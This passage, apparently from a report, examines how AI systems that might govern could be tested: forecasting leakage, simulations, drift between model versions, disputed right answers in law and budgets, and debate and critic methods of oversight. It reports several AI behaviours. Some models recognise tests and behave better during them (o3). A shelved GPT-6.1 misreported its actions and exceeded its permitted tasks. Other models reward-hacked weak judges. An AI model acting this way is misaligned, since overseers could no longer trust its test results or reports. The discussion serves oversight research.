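A current model tested on whether to close the borders in January 2020 may recommend closure because it reasons well about epidemics, or because it has read thousands of articles about Covid-19. Removing the date and the name of the virus would not help much, since the remaining details are easy to recognise. Removing those too would leave a case that no longer resembles the one the government faced.

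*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models predict the course of public policy, shows how hard it is to get rid of leakage. The benchmark covers 1,233 laws, bills and other policy instruments concerning AI. Models must predict whether a measure will be adopted, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. The test measures date from 2024 or later, and the main forecasting model is an old version of GPT-3.5 whose training data end in September 2021.

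That model should not know how the test cases turned out. But when Le and colleagues asked it for six facts about outcomes from 2023 onwards, it produced four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model, produced all six. Six questions are not many, and a model could guess some of the answers. However, a small model called Qwen3 4B produced only one of the six facts and yet reproduced later events well in another test, so Le and colleagues conclude that a low score on direct questions does not prove that a model lacks knowledge of later events.

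Testing only on measures newer than the model's training data would avoid leakage, but Le and colleagues explain that they cannot yet do this properly for the question of whether a measure passes. When a legislature adopts a bill, the result is known at once. A bill that fails may sit in committee until the session ends, which can take up to two years, and by then it is no longer recent. Among measures new enough to be free of leakage, they could find only three definite failures: a state bill that a governor vetoed and two international measures that their sponsors withdrew. That is far too few to show whether a model can tell failures from successes.

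They have therefore set aside 68 dated predictions about pending measures, which they plan to score after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027. This is the right method, but it is slow. By the time the predictions can be scored, a government is likely to be considering a newer model than the one that made them.

A good score can easily be misleading. Congress enacted only 14 of the 558 AI-related bills in the records Le and colleagues used, so a program that always answered "no" would be right more than 97% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on bills that were enacted and bills that were not, so always answering "no" scores 0.5.

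Given the text of a measure, the main forecasting method scored 0.80, lower than the 0.86 scored by a baseline that used only the measure's jurisdiction. Adding information about the events that led up to the measure raised the method's score to 0.89, so it seems to have learned something from the circumstances, but it did only slightly better than the baseline. For a different set of measures, American bills, most of the summaries gave away the outcome, so models were given only the titles and scored between 0.51 and 0.55. Because the bills were different, the drop is not a clean measure of the leak's effect, but it is still a reason to be suspicious of the higher scores.

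Live forecasting contests avoid leakage because contestants submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answer. AI systems have done well in them. In the summer of 2025, a system built by Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, where most entrants were human. A good result in such a contest is much better evidence than a good result on a backtest.

But choosing what to do requires forecasting what would happen under each option, not just what will happen. A contest can ask for one forecast with the borders closed and another with them open, but it can score only the forecast for the policy that was adopted. So the problem of selective labels comes back, even without leakage.

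### What simulations and games leave out

The real world shows the result of only one choice, but testers can try all of them in a simulation. In a simulated epidemic, a system can close the borders in one run and leave them open in the next, and testers can compare the death tolls. They can also include disasters that have never happened, so a model can't rely on remembering the outcome.

The simulated death tolls follow from the designers' assumptions. If the simulation understates how many people would cross the border illegally, closing the border will look better than it is, and running the simulation a million times won't reveal the mistake. Engineers can check a flight simulator against real flights, but designers of political simulations have far less to check theirs against and often don't try. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people,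 15 of which relied only on their results seeming plausible.

Le and colleagues' own work shows how much results can depend on the set-up. They simulated negotiations among 13 parties, including governments and chipmakers, over the 2022 American controls on exporting advanced chips to China. None of the 77 coalitions that formed included both an American and a Chinese party. When the researchers instructed each party to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both. Le and colleagues say the contrast comes from the instruction and is not a finding about politics. A system that proposed a joint American and Chinese agreement would therefore look naive in the first simulation and sensible in the second.

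*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains why foreign policy is especially hard to simulate. In the board game Diplomacy, which researchers often use to test AI systems, players have a fixed list of moves and cannot abolish the rules. Real governments can invent new kinds of agreement, and their negotiations can dissolve the institutions that enforce the old ones. Governments also hide what they want and deliberately mislead each other, so even years later an evaluator may not know what the other side would have accepted. They pursue several aims at once, such as security, trade and winning the next election, whereas simulated negotiators usually try to maximise one or two numbers.

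Pozniak and Sania note that diplomatic simulations rarely account for whether an agreement lasts. They also rarely assess how negotiators build trust or handle a deadlock, which can matter as much as the terms. A system could get an excellent score by extracting every possible concession from a neighbouring country, which might then spend the next decade seeking revenge.

To measure how much research addresses this, Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of publications from between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract. They searched for terms related to AI, evaluation and statecraft, then examined the 1,370 most promising candidates more closely, using language models to help classify them. Only 12 papers, or 0.015%, were relevant. Five evaluated AI systems on real questions of statecraft, such as whether models would escalate a military crisis. The other seven used stand-ins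 such as the games Diplomacy and Civilization.

Pozniak and Sania also checked 500 of the roughly 78,600 records their search had excluded and found no relevant papers. By the same 3/n rule that applies to test rulings, this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 470 papers across all the excluded records. They probably missed far fewer, because the search was designed to catch too much rather than too little. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may also have secret evaluations, but these would give the public no basis for trusting a system.

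### Testing the parts of a decision

Pozniak and Sania propose dividing the work of a foreign ministry into limited tasks, testing AI systems on each, and having people combine the results, rather than building a better simulation of diplomacy as a whole. The tasks include mapping the countries involved in a dispute and their interests and constraints, detecting signs that a conflict is escalating, listing policy options, checking the wording of a draft agreement, and monitoring whether the parties comply with it.

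For each task, researchers would specify in writing what information the system gets, what a person does with its output, and how to score it. They would also separate what testers can check directly from what experts have to judge and what nobody can resolve. For example, they would ask testers whether a report cites its sources accurately, but not whether a system has "solved" a foreign policy problem, because testers can't check that. Where possible, researchers would compare people working alone, the system working alone, and the two together.

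This is a sensible way to test today's limited systems, and much of it would work outside foreign policy. In the border decision, epidemiologists could test the forecast, lawyers could check the draft order, and customs officers could judge whether it can be enforced. Many of these tasks come up often enough to provide hundreds of test cases, but the whole decision comes up perhaps once in a decade.

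However, a system can do well on each task and still make bad decisions. If a decision needs five tasks, each of which the system gets right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. A more troublesome problem is that a decision can be bad even when every part passes its own test. Suppose the forecast correctly shows that closing the borders will delay the epidemic by a month, assuming nobody gets in. The draft order is lawful because it exempts lorry drivers, who have to be let in to bring food. The order will not produce the forecast delay because the forecast assumed there would be no exemptions. Somebody has to notice this mismatch, but none of the five tasks includes checking for it.

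Someone also has to weigh the results of the separate tasks against each other, for example by deciding how much separation of families a month's delay is worth. In Pozniak and Sania's proposal, an accountable official answers such questions, and they say explicitly that their tests are for workflows under human supervision. An AI governor, unlike an adviser, would combine and weigh the results itself. Good performance on every separate task would therefore support using the system as an adviser, but would leave its ability to do this combining and weighing untested.

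### Models that recognise a test

All these tests also rely on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. Software does not always do so. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test.

Volkswagen's engineers added that behaviour deliberately, but a language model can acquire something similar without anyone intending it. Its training data contain many descriptions of AI tests, and training may reward it for behaving well in situations that look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Even without any intent to deceive, a model may treat an implausible scenario as an exercise, much as a person takes more risks in a driving game than on the road.

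In September 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study on reducing covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take such actions, the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that recognizing this made covert actions less common. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. The rate in ordinary use might therefore be higher than 0.4%, and the tests could not measure how much higher.

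Evaluation awareness can make a good result much weaker evidence that a system is sound. In the earlier example, sound systems pass the test 95% of the time and unsound ones 20%, so a pass raises the minister's confidence from 50% to 83%. If an unsound system recognises half of all tests and behaves like a sound one whenever it does, it will pass 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is sound by only 0.95/0.575, or about 1.65, and raises her confidence to 62%. If an unsound system recognised every test, it would pass as often as a sound one, so a pass would be no evidence of soundness.

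Failures are still informative, because a system that behaves badly when it probably has a reason to behave well is unlikely to improve in office. In the same example, a failure lowers her confidence from 50% to about 11%, compared with 6% if the system could not recognise tests.

A recent case shows that such failures occur and that companies sometimes act on them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests GPT-6.1 did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the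 bar".

This is evidence that tests before release can catch misbehaviour even in a clever model. GPT-6.1 was among the most capable models in existence, and the company gave up a planned product because the tests caught it misbehaving. But we can't tell from this case how often tests miss such behaviour. A model that behaves badly and fails gets into the news, while one that recognises the tests and passes looks just like a good model until something goes wrong.

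Testers can make a test harder for a system to recognise by using realistic cases, or by having the system decide real cases in parallel with officials. But the system may still act differently if it detects that its decisions will have no effect. This problem is worse in the border case, because the most worrying possibility is that a system would behave well until it had emergency powers. Testers cannot give it real emergency powers, and it might well recognise simulated ones.

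### The version in office

Even a perfect test applies only to the version tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company used the time to establish stronger safeguards. It also briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

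The new model differed from the old one in more than the repaired fault. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI classifies it as a "critical" risk in cybersecurity and a "high" one in biology and chemistry. It is also the company's first public system to reach the "high" level for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. These ratings don't measure whether the model would govern well, but they do show that a new version can differ in ways that matter for safety. An examiner who had spent a year testing its predecessor would have to find out which of her results still held.

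A government could keep using the version it tested for a while, and for a narrow task such as calculating benefits this may be the best policy. But the system would fall behind newer ones. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on one demanding benchmark at less than a third of the cost. A finance ministry will not want to pay three times as much for a slightly worse system indefinitely. A frozen model also lacks information about laws or viruses that appeared after its training, unless somebody supplies it, and its security flaws remain open until somebody changes the model.

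A system can change even if the model does not. Officials may rewrite its instructions, connect it to a new database or give it permission to send orders directly. Srivastava and Sah treat temporal validity as a basic requirement of good evidence, meaning that evidence about an AI system has to stay current as the system and its surroundings change. Precautions that make a test safer may also make it less like the job. Testers will often want to keep a powerful model off the internet, for the same reason that OpenAI did, but a governor managing an epidemic would need live data from hospitals and airports.

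Testers can keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them after every change to the AI. If the new version makes the same rulings as the old one, some of the old evidence presumably still applies. If it decides 30 cases differently, lawyers and epidemiologists can study those 30 instead of starting over. Software engineers routinely test this way, and it would catch many accidental changes, but test cases that are reused often may end up in the training data.

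Testers would also have to know how much one version's rulings vary when the case stays the same. Le and colleagues ran models at the setting meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible, but when they sent identical requests twice, the answers differed on a fifth of the predictions in their smallest test. If an AI governor varied that much, two identical applicants could get different rulings, and an examiner who saw 200 of 1,000 test rulings change after an update could not tell whether the update had caused any of the changes.

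## What counts as a right answer in government and law

Even if examiners had realistic test cases and a system that behaved the same way in tests as in office, they would still have to judge whether its rulings were right. A tax calculation can be checked against a correct answer, but many other rulings have no such answer. People want incompatible things from their government, the effects of a decision can take decades to appear, and choosing what to measure favours some people's aims over others'.

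### One budget decision, three kinds of question

Rulings raise factual questions about what is or would be true, legal questions about what the law requires or allows, and value questions about what matters and how much. Important rulings usually raise all three.

Suppose a regional government has £100 million left, enough for a stroke unit or a new sea wall but not both. An AI governor chooses the stroke unit. It forecasts that the unit would save eight lives a year for 20 years, and that the wall would save an average of three lives a year for 80 years.

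The forecast is factually right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, but it is hard to check. The wall saves lives only in severe storms, and the next one could come this winter or in 2070. The officials who approved the system will have retired long before there have been enough storms to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

The ruling also depends on the law. Say a statute gives the region until 1 March to publish its budget and requires it to keep coastal protection "adequate". Lawyers will agree on whether the region met the deadline, but they may well disagree about whether the old wall is adequate, and both sides may have reasonable arguments.

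If the forecast is right and the old wall is adequate, the stroke unit would save 160 lives and the wall 240, so the ruling looks wrong. But many of the wall's benefits come much later. If a saved life counts for about 3% less with each year of delay, the totals become about 119 for the stroke unit and 91 for the wall, and the ruling looks right. Part of such a discount may reflect facts, such as the chance that people will have left the town by 2090. But whether a life saved in 2090 should count for less merely because it is later is a question of values, which data on storms cannot settle.

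So an examiner's mark for this ruling depends on the discount rate she chooses. The calculation also leaves out the homes behind the wall, which their owners would surely want her to count. The choice of marking scheme is political because whoever writes the scheme settles much of the budget decision.

A legal question can also contain a value question that is easy to miss. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes an old dispute about what a contract is. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the duty to keep a contract meant only that you must pay damages if you don't. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks deliberately breaking a contract wrongs the other party in a way that damages alone cannot remedy. If an AI governor had to decide whether a supplier must deliver or only pay compensation, an examiner who agreed with Holmes might mark its ruling differently from one who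 agreed with Shiffrin.

### A war-crimes appeal

Experiments with real judges show how hard it can be to say who decided a case correctly. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The versions differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and in whether the precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it.

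The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy, and didn't mention the defendant's characteristics.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

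To make the model decide more like a judge, the researchers then asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they also explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Neither had much effect. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that another language model drafted and Posner and Saran edited, GPT-4o dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant even when it acknowledged them.

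The evidence about the judges is limited. Only about eight judges saw each version (Posner and Saran count 31 in total, Spamann and Klöhn 32), so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The precedent was also weak.

Did GPT-4o do better or worse than the judges? If the right answer is the one the law prescribes, it did better. But most people would not want a law student as their judge. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote the argument in *Judge AI* that judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can "depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes". Posner and Saran suggest in their introduction that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on "jurisprudential questions that have stumped scholars for centuries".

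The resemblance to students is weak evidence by itself. Experience may teach judges when a rule would do harm, or it may only make them more confident in their own sympathies. And if these judges had good reasons for departing from precedent, it is awkward that they left them out of their opinions, where a higher court could have examined them.

### A car accident and two meanings of "error"

The other experiment concerned a more ordinary dispute, a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the case. The judges had to work out whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which mattered because only one state capped damages.

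Klerman and Spamann set the case in a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Under Wyoming's rule, the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's standard, it applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which here pointed to the state where both parties lived. The researchers also varied which of the two states the accident happened in and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

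In *Silicon Formalism*, the follow-up to *Judge AI*, GPT-5 decided the same case and followed the law in every run, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The judges had followed the law 52% of the time.

The judges followed the law 52% of the time, barely better than flipping a coin, since they had only two states to choose from. A judge who always chose the state without a cap would have followed the law half the time, because each state's law is the correct one in half of the versions.

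However, an "error" in *Silicon Formalism*, as in the original experiment, is a departure from the law, which is not necessarily a mistake. Under South Dakota's standard, judges weigh each state's connections to the case, so a judge who reaches an unusual result may be using the discretion this gives her. The paper leaves open whether GPT-5's perfect score makes it a better judge than a human or a worse one.

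If the judges were using their discretion well, they should have departed from the law mainly under South Dakota's standard, which gives them discretion. They did follow the law more often under Wyoming's rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published, the researchers say that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to decide by the older rule instead. This looks more like habit or misunderstanding than good use of discretion.

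The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, but they showed some bias towards plaintiffs. In an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) note that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Perhaps they thought the cap unjust, as many people would, but Wyoming's rule does not authorise a judge to act on that view. It seems fair to call the departures errors, at least in the Wyoming versions.

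GPT-5's score has weaknesses too. A version of the original experiment was public from 2021, so the model may have seen it in training. And a perfect record on eight versions of one accident is little evidence of how the model would do in other areas of law. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, adds that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions. If the real reasons for decisions are often missing from those opinions, a model that follows the official story may not decide cases the way judges do.

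*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared how people and AI models handle the tension between rules and fairness. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash against laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced law against justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do made them only somewhat less rigid.

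How these models handle a conflict between law and justice therefore depends heavily on their instructions. If one of them were an AI governor, whoever wrote its instructions would be settling a value question for every case in the country.

### Who is mistaken when graders disagree

Law exams raise the same difficulty, with lower stakes and more data. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had a language model regrade final exams that professors had already graded. The model was GPT-5, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Dan Schwarcz* (2026), and the sample was 205 answers from four exams, according to *GradeLegal* (2026), a later study of German exams. The model's grades correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93 when it had a detailed rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and at up to 0.80 without explicit guidance.

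Posner, who also took part in this study, rejects treating the professor's grade as the truth and any difference as the model's mistake. "There isn't an objective grade," he says in University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, only a range of reasonable ones. Professors get tired, their standards drift, and the first exam in the pile influences how they grade the rest. Posner's co-author Daniel Schwarcz thinks it is impossible to know whether the professor or the model graded better, and that the AI's grades may have been more accurate, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Dan Schwarcz* (2025).

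Law professors disagree when they grade the same answers. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When 15 or 16 examiners graded a German mock exam, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

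This limits how closely even a perfect grader could match a professor's grades. In the standard statistical model, a grade is the answer's true quality plus random error, and a perfect grader's correlation with one professor equals the square root of that professor's reliability. For a reliability of 0.58, this is about 0.76. If the professors in the new study were as unreliable as those in 1968, a correlation of 0.93 would be higher than a perfect grader could reach, and the model must have reproduced some of the professor's quirks. We don't know whether they were, but Posner says that a more structured rubric brings the model closer to one particular professor's approach.

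Averaging grades from many graders makes them more reliable. The mean grade of all 17 professors in 1968 had a reliability of 0.96. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between graders. Nagl reports that longer answers tend to get higher grades, and if all 17 professors gave undeserved credit for length, the average grades of long answers would also be too high.

### Why agreement with experts is a poor yardstick

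For yes/no questions, the problem with using experts as the yardstick is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that the experts are right and q the probability that the system is right. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If experts are right 80% of the time, a perfect system agrees with them only 80% of the time. A system that copies their every decision, as in the bail example, agrees with them 100% of the time but is right only 80% of the time. (The formula does not apply to this system because its errors are not independent of the experts' errors.) A tester who ranked the two systems by agreement would choose the copying system over the perfect one.

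If we don't assume independence, 80% agreement with these experts is compatible with any accuracy from 60% to 100%. Over 1,000 cases, the experts are right in 800 and the system disagrees with them in 200. Exactly one side is right in each disagreement. The system is therefore right in all 1,000 cases if it is right in every disagreement, and in only 600 if the experts are.

With 95% agreement, the range narrows to between 75% and 85%. This is useful to a benefits office that wants a system about as good as its staff, but such a system can't be much better than the staff. Agreement is the wrong measure for a governor far more capable than any human, because every case that the governor gets right and the experts get wrong lowers its score.

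Better experts would reduce the problem, and so would taking a majority vote. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But experts who studied the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes, and a value question may have no right answer.

Testers also have to choose which experts to compare the AI with. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the votes of 16 US Supreme Court justices with those of 40 language models, which researchers asked to vote on 1,749 of the court's cases. Some models, such as GPT 5.4 Mini, were near the middle of the ideological range, while others were more liberal than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. (The most liberal were small models, which may not have understood every case.) A test that rewarded agreement with Jackson would rank the models differently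 from one that rewarded agreement with a conservative justice. Choosing between those tests means taking a side in the disputes that divide the court.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give the same item more than one rating. Evaluators often combine several people's ratings into a single "gold label", and can then count a reasonable answer as an error.

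Nagl explains that under German examination law, examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, though they may give it fewer points than a stronger one. Testers of an AI governor could likewise fail only the rulings that no competent lawyer or official would defend. This would catch gross errors without assuming that every case has one right answer. But experts would still have to decide what is defensible, and they might reject a good ruling because nobody had thought of it before. Nagl found no study testing whether automatic graders credit defensible alternatives, even in law exams.

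Another option is to ask experts which of two answers is better without telling them who wrote which. This at least lets a system score higher than people. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* describes a study in which 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers blind. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, and flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of the human ones.

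This is good evidence that current systems can answer such questions at least as well as professors, by the professors' own standards. But an expert can prefer the better answer only if she can recognise it, and good writing may sway her. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of using language models to interpret the law, warns that the models' fluency is "deeply misleading". Methods such as debate between AI systems are meant to help people judge answers they could not have produced themselves.

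### What testers can still mark

However, much official work is plainly right or wrong. For example, a statute may set the amount of a family's benefit according to its income and number of children. In the budget example, testers can check that the costs add up to no more than £100 million, that the region published the budget by 1 March and that every report the system cited exists. Courts increasingly receive filings with invented citations, according to Posner's lecture, so the last check is worth making. Checks like these may cover nearly everything that matters in a narrow job such as calculating benefits.

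Testers can also check whether the AI rules the same way in like cases, often without knowing the right answer. They can change a legally irrelevant detail, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the ruling changes. When the law allows only one answer to a yes-or-no question, one of two conflicting rulings must be wrong. So if the ruling changes in 10% of these pairs of cases, at least 5% of the rulings are wrong.

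AI systems may well do better than people on this test. Nagl cites research showing that grades in German state law exams differ by candidates' gender and the origin of their names. Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's.

However, a consistency test shows only the minimum number of errors a system makes, because a system that rejects every application is perfectly consistent. Testers also have to decide which differences between cases should not affect a ruling, which is easy for a name but not always for other details. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o treated the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants alike, while the judges treated them differently. Whether this counts in the model's favour depends on whether a judge should ever consider a defendant's character, and the two readings of the experiment disagree about that.

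More importantly, the parts of a decision that can be checked may not settle it. A budget that pays for the stroke unit and one that pays for the sea wall could both pass every check of arithmetic, law and consistency. These checks can show that a system is unfit for office, but a system that passes them all could still regularly choose the worse of two lawful budgets. If both choices are defensible, there may be no correct answer to test against. Posner would rather have a human make such close calls, even if the choice amounts to a coin flip.

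A legislature could make more of the decision checkable by answering some value questions in advance. For example, it could fix the discount rate and say how many homes are worth as much as one life. Testers could then check whether the ruling follows from the forecast and those numbers. This would be an improvement because citizens could see the numbers and argue about them. But legislators can't foresee every conflict between aims, and a fixed number can give terrible results in a case nobody anticipated. Officials would then have to decide whether the system should follow the number anyway, which is the same choice judges face when a rule seems unjust.

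## Whether weaker judges can check a stronger decision-maker

A minister who could not write an epidemic forecast may still be able to spot a mistake in one. Methods that weaker judges use to try to assess a more capable system's work are called scalable oversight, and they rest on the hope that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is true of a sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. If it were also true of rulings, people could catch an AI governor's mistakes without being as capable as the governor.

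### When software can check the answer

Mathematics is the best case for this hope. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model, then unreleased, had solved ten problems, each open for at least ten years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices. The model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof step by step. The manuscript is 249 pages long, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean versions contain no unproved steps.

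A mathematician who couldn't have found these proofs can check them without trusting Astra or reading the 249 pages, but she has to trust the checking software and confirm that each formal theorem matches the problem people wanted solved. Confirming the match can be tricky, but a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. Without such software, even mathematics is hard to check. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are difficult to verify without expert review.

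Suppose an AI governor orders the borders closed for sixty days because it forecasts that this will save 18,000 lives. No software can check this order the way Lean checks a proof, because nobody has axioms for how a new virus spreads or how smugglers respond to a closed road, and nobody can formally define a good border policy. The minister has until midnight to decide whether to suspend the order. Researchers have proposed several ways to help a judge in her position.

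### Two systems argue and a person decides

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The question has to offer a choice between answers, such as whether the closure will save at least 10,000 lives. The minister, as judge, reads their arguments over several rounds and picks a side. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

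Suppose the system defending the closure claims that it will cut arrivals by 95%. Its opponent points to a clause that exempts lorry drivers, who make up a third of arrivals. Debate works well here because the minister, who would probably have missed the clause, can easily read it once somebody shows it to her. But if the systems disagree about how many infected people have no symptoms, and each cites a different statistical analysis, she can't check either analysis and may simply believe whichever system sounds more confident.

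In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, but the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. When researchers removed this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

In their own experiments, which used no hidden text, Carro and colleagues showed people pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific developments such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for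 one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate helped, but the judges were still wrong 42.4% of the time, on questions where random guessing would be wrong half the time. If the minister's verdicts were this accurate, each would multiply the odds that the winning side is right by only about 1.4 (57.6/42.4). Groups did better when the researchers combined several people's votes and gave confident voters more weight, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

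The experiment closest to a policy question is Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half sceptical, to judge contested claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a lone adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among the sceptics, debate's advantage over a lone adviser was not statistically significant.

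One of the claims was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. An AI governor would need to know this, but it would also have to predict who would wear a mask if ordered to, and decide whether the benefit justified the order. Researchers choose questions with known answers so they can tell whether the debate led judges towards the truth. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) tested its system on policy questions without known answers. The system won 17 of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, but another AI model chose the winners. This is evidence that the system could persuade that model, but it doesn't show that its policies would have worked.

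### A second system looks for mistakes

An AI-written critique is simpler than a debate. A second AI system receives the border order, the forecast and the supporting documents, and looks for flaws. The minister reads the order and the critique, then decides whether to let the order stand.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a weaker judge can check a stronger model on programming problems and abstract puzzles, with AI models in every role. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with hearing only from the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judges improved mostly by rejecting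 wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes sense that a critic helps only when it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge verifies what it says.

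The minister can check that the order exempts lorry drivers. But if the critic objects that the forecast underestimates transmission in schools, she probably has to trust the critic, and critics sometimes invent problems.

The critic finding nothing wrong is reassuring only if it would have caught a serious flaw. Suppose it objects to 60% of unsound orders and, mistakenly, to 10% of sound ones. If it doesn't object to an order, the odds that the order is sound are multiplied by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If the critic missed the same kinds of flaws as the governor and caught only 15% of unsound orders, the odds would be multiplied by just 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06.

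Developers can also use critics while training a system. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge approved of its solution. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them from the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its approval rate rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and, more importantly, stayed near the peak as training continued.

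The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. With no length limit, it soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they concede that this can stop a critic from explaining a complicated point. A serious objection to an epidemic forecast might well need more space.

### Splitting the order into questions people can answer

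The third method breaks the order into smaller and smaller questions until a person can answer each one, such as how many people cross the border each day, how many of them are infected, and how many would find another way in. A judge sees one small question at a time, with the system's answer and its evidence, and marks the answer right or wrong. The marks are combined into a verdict on the whole order.

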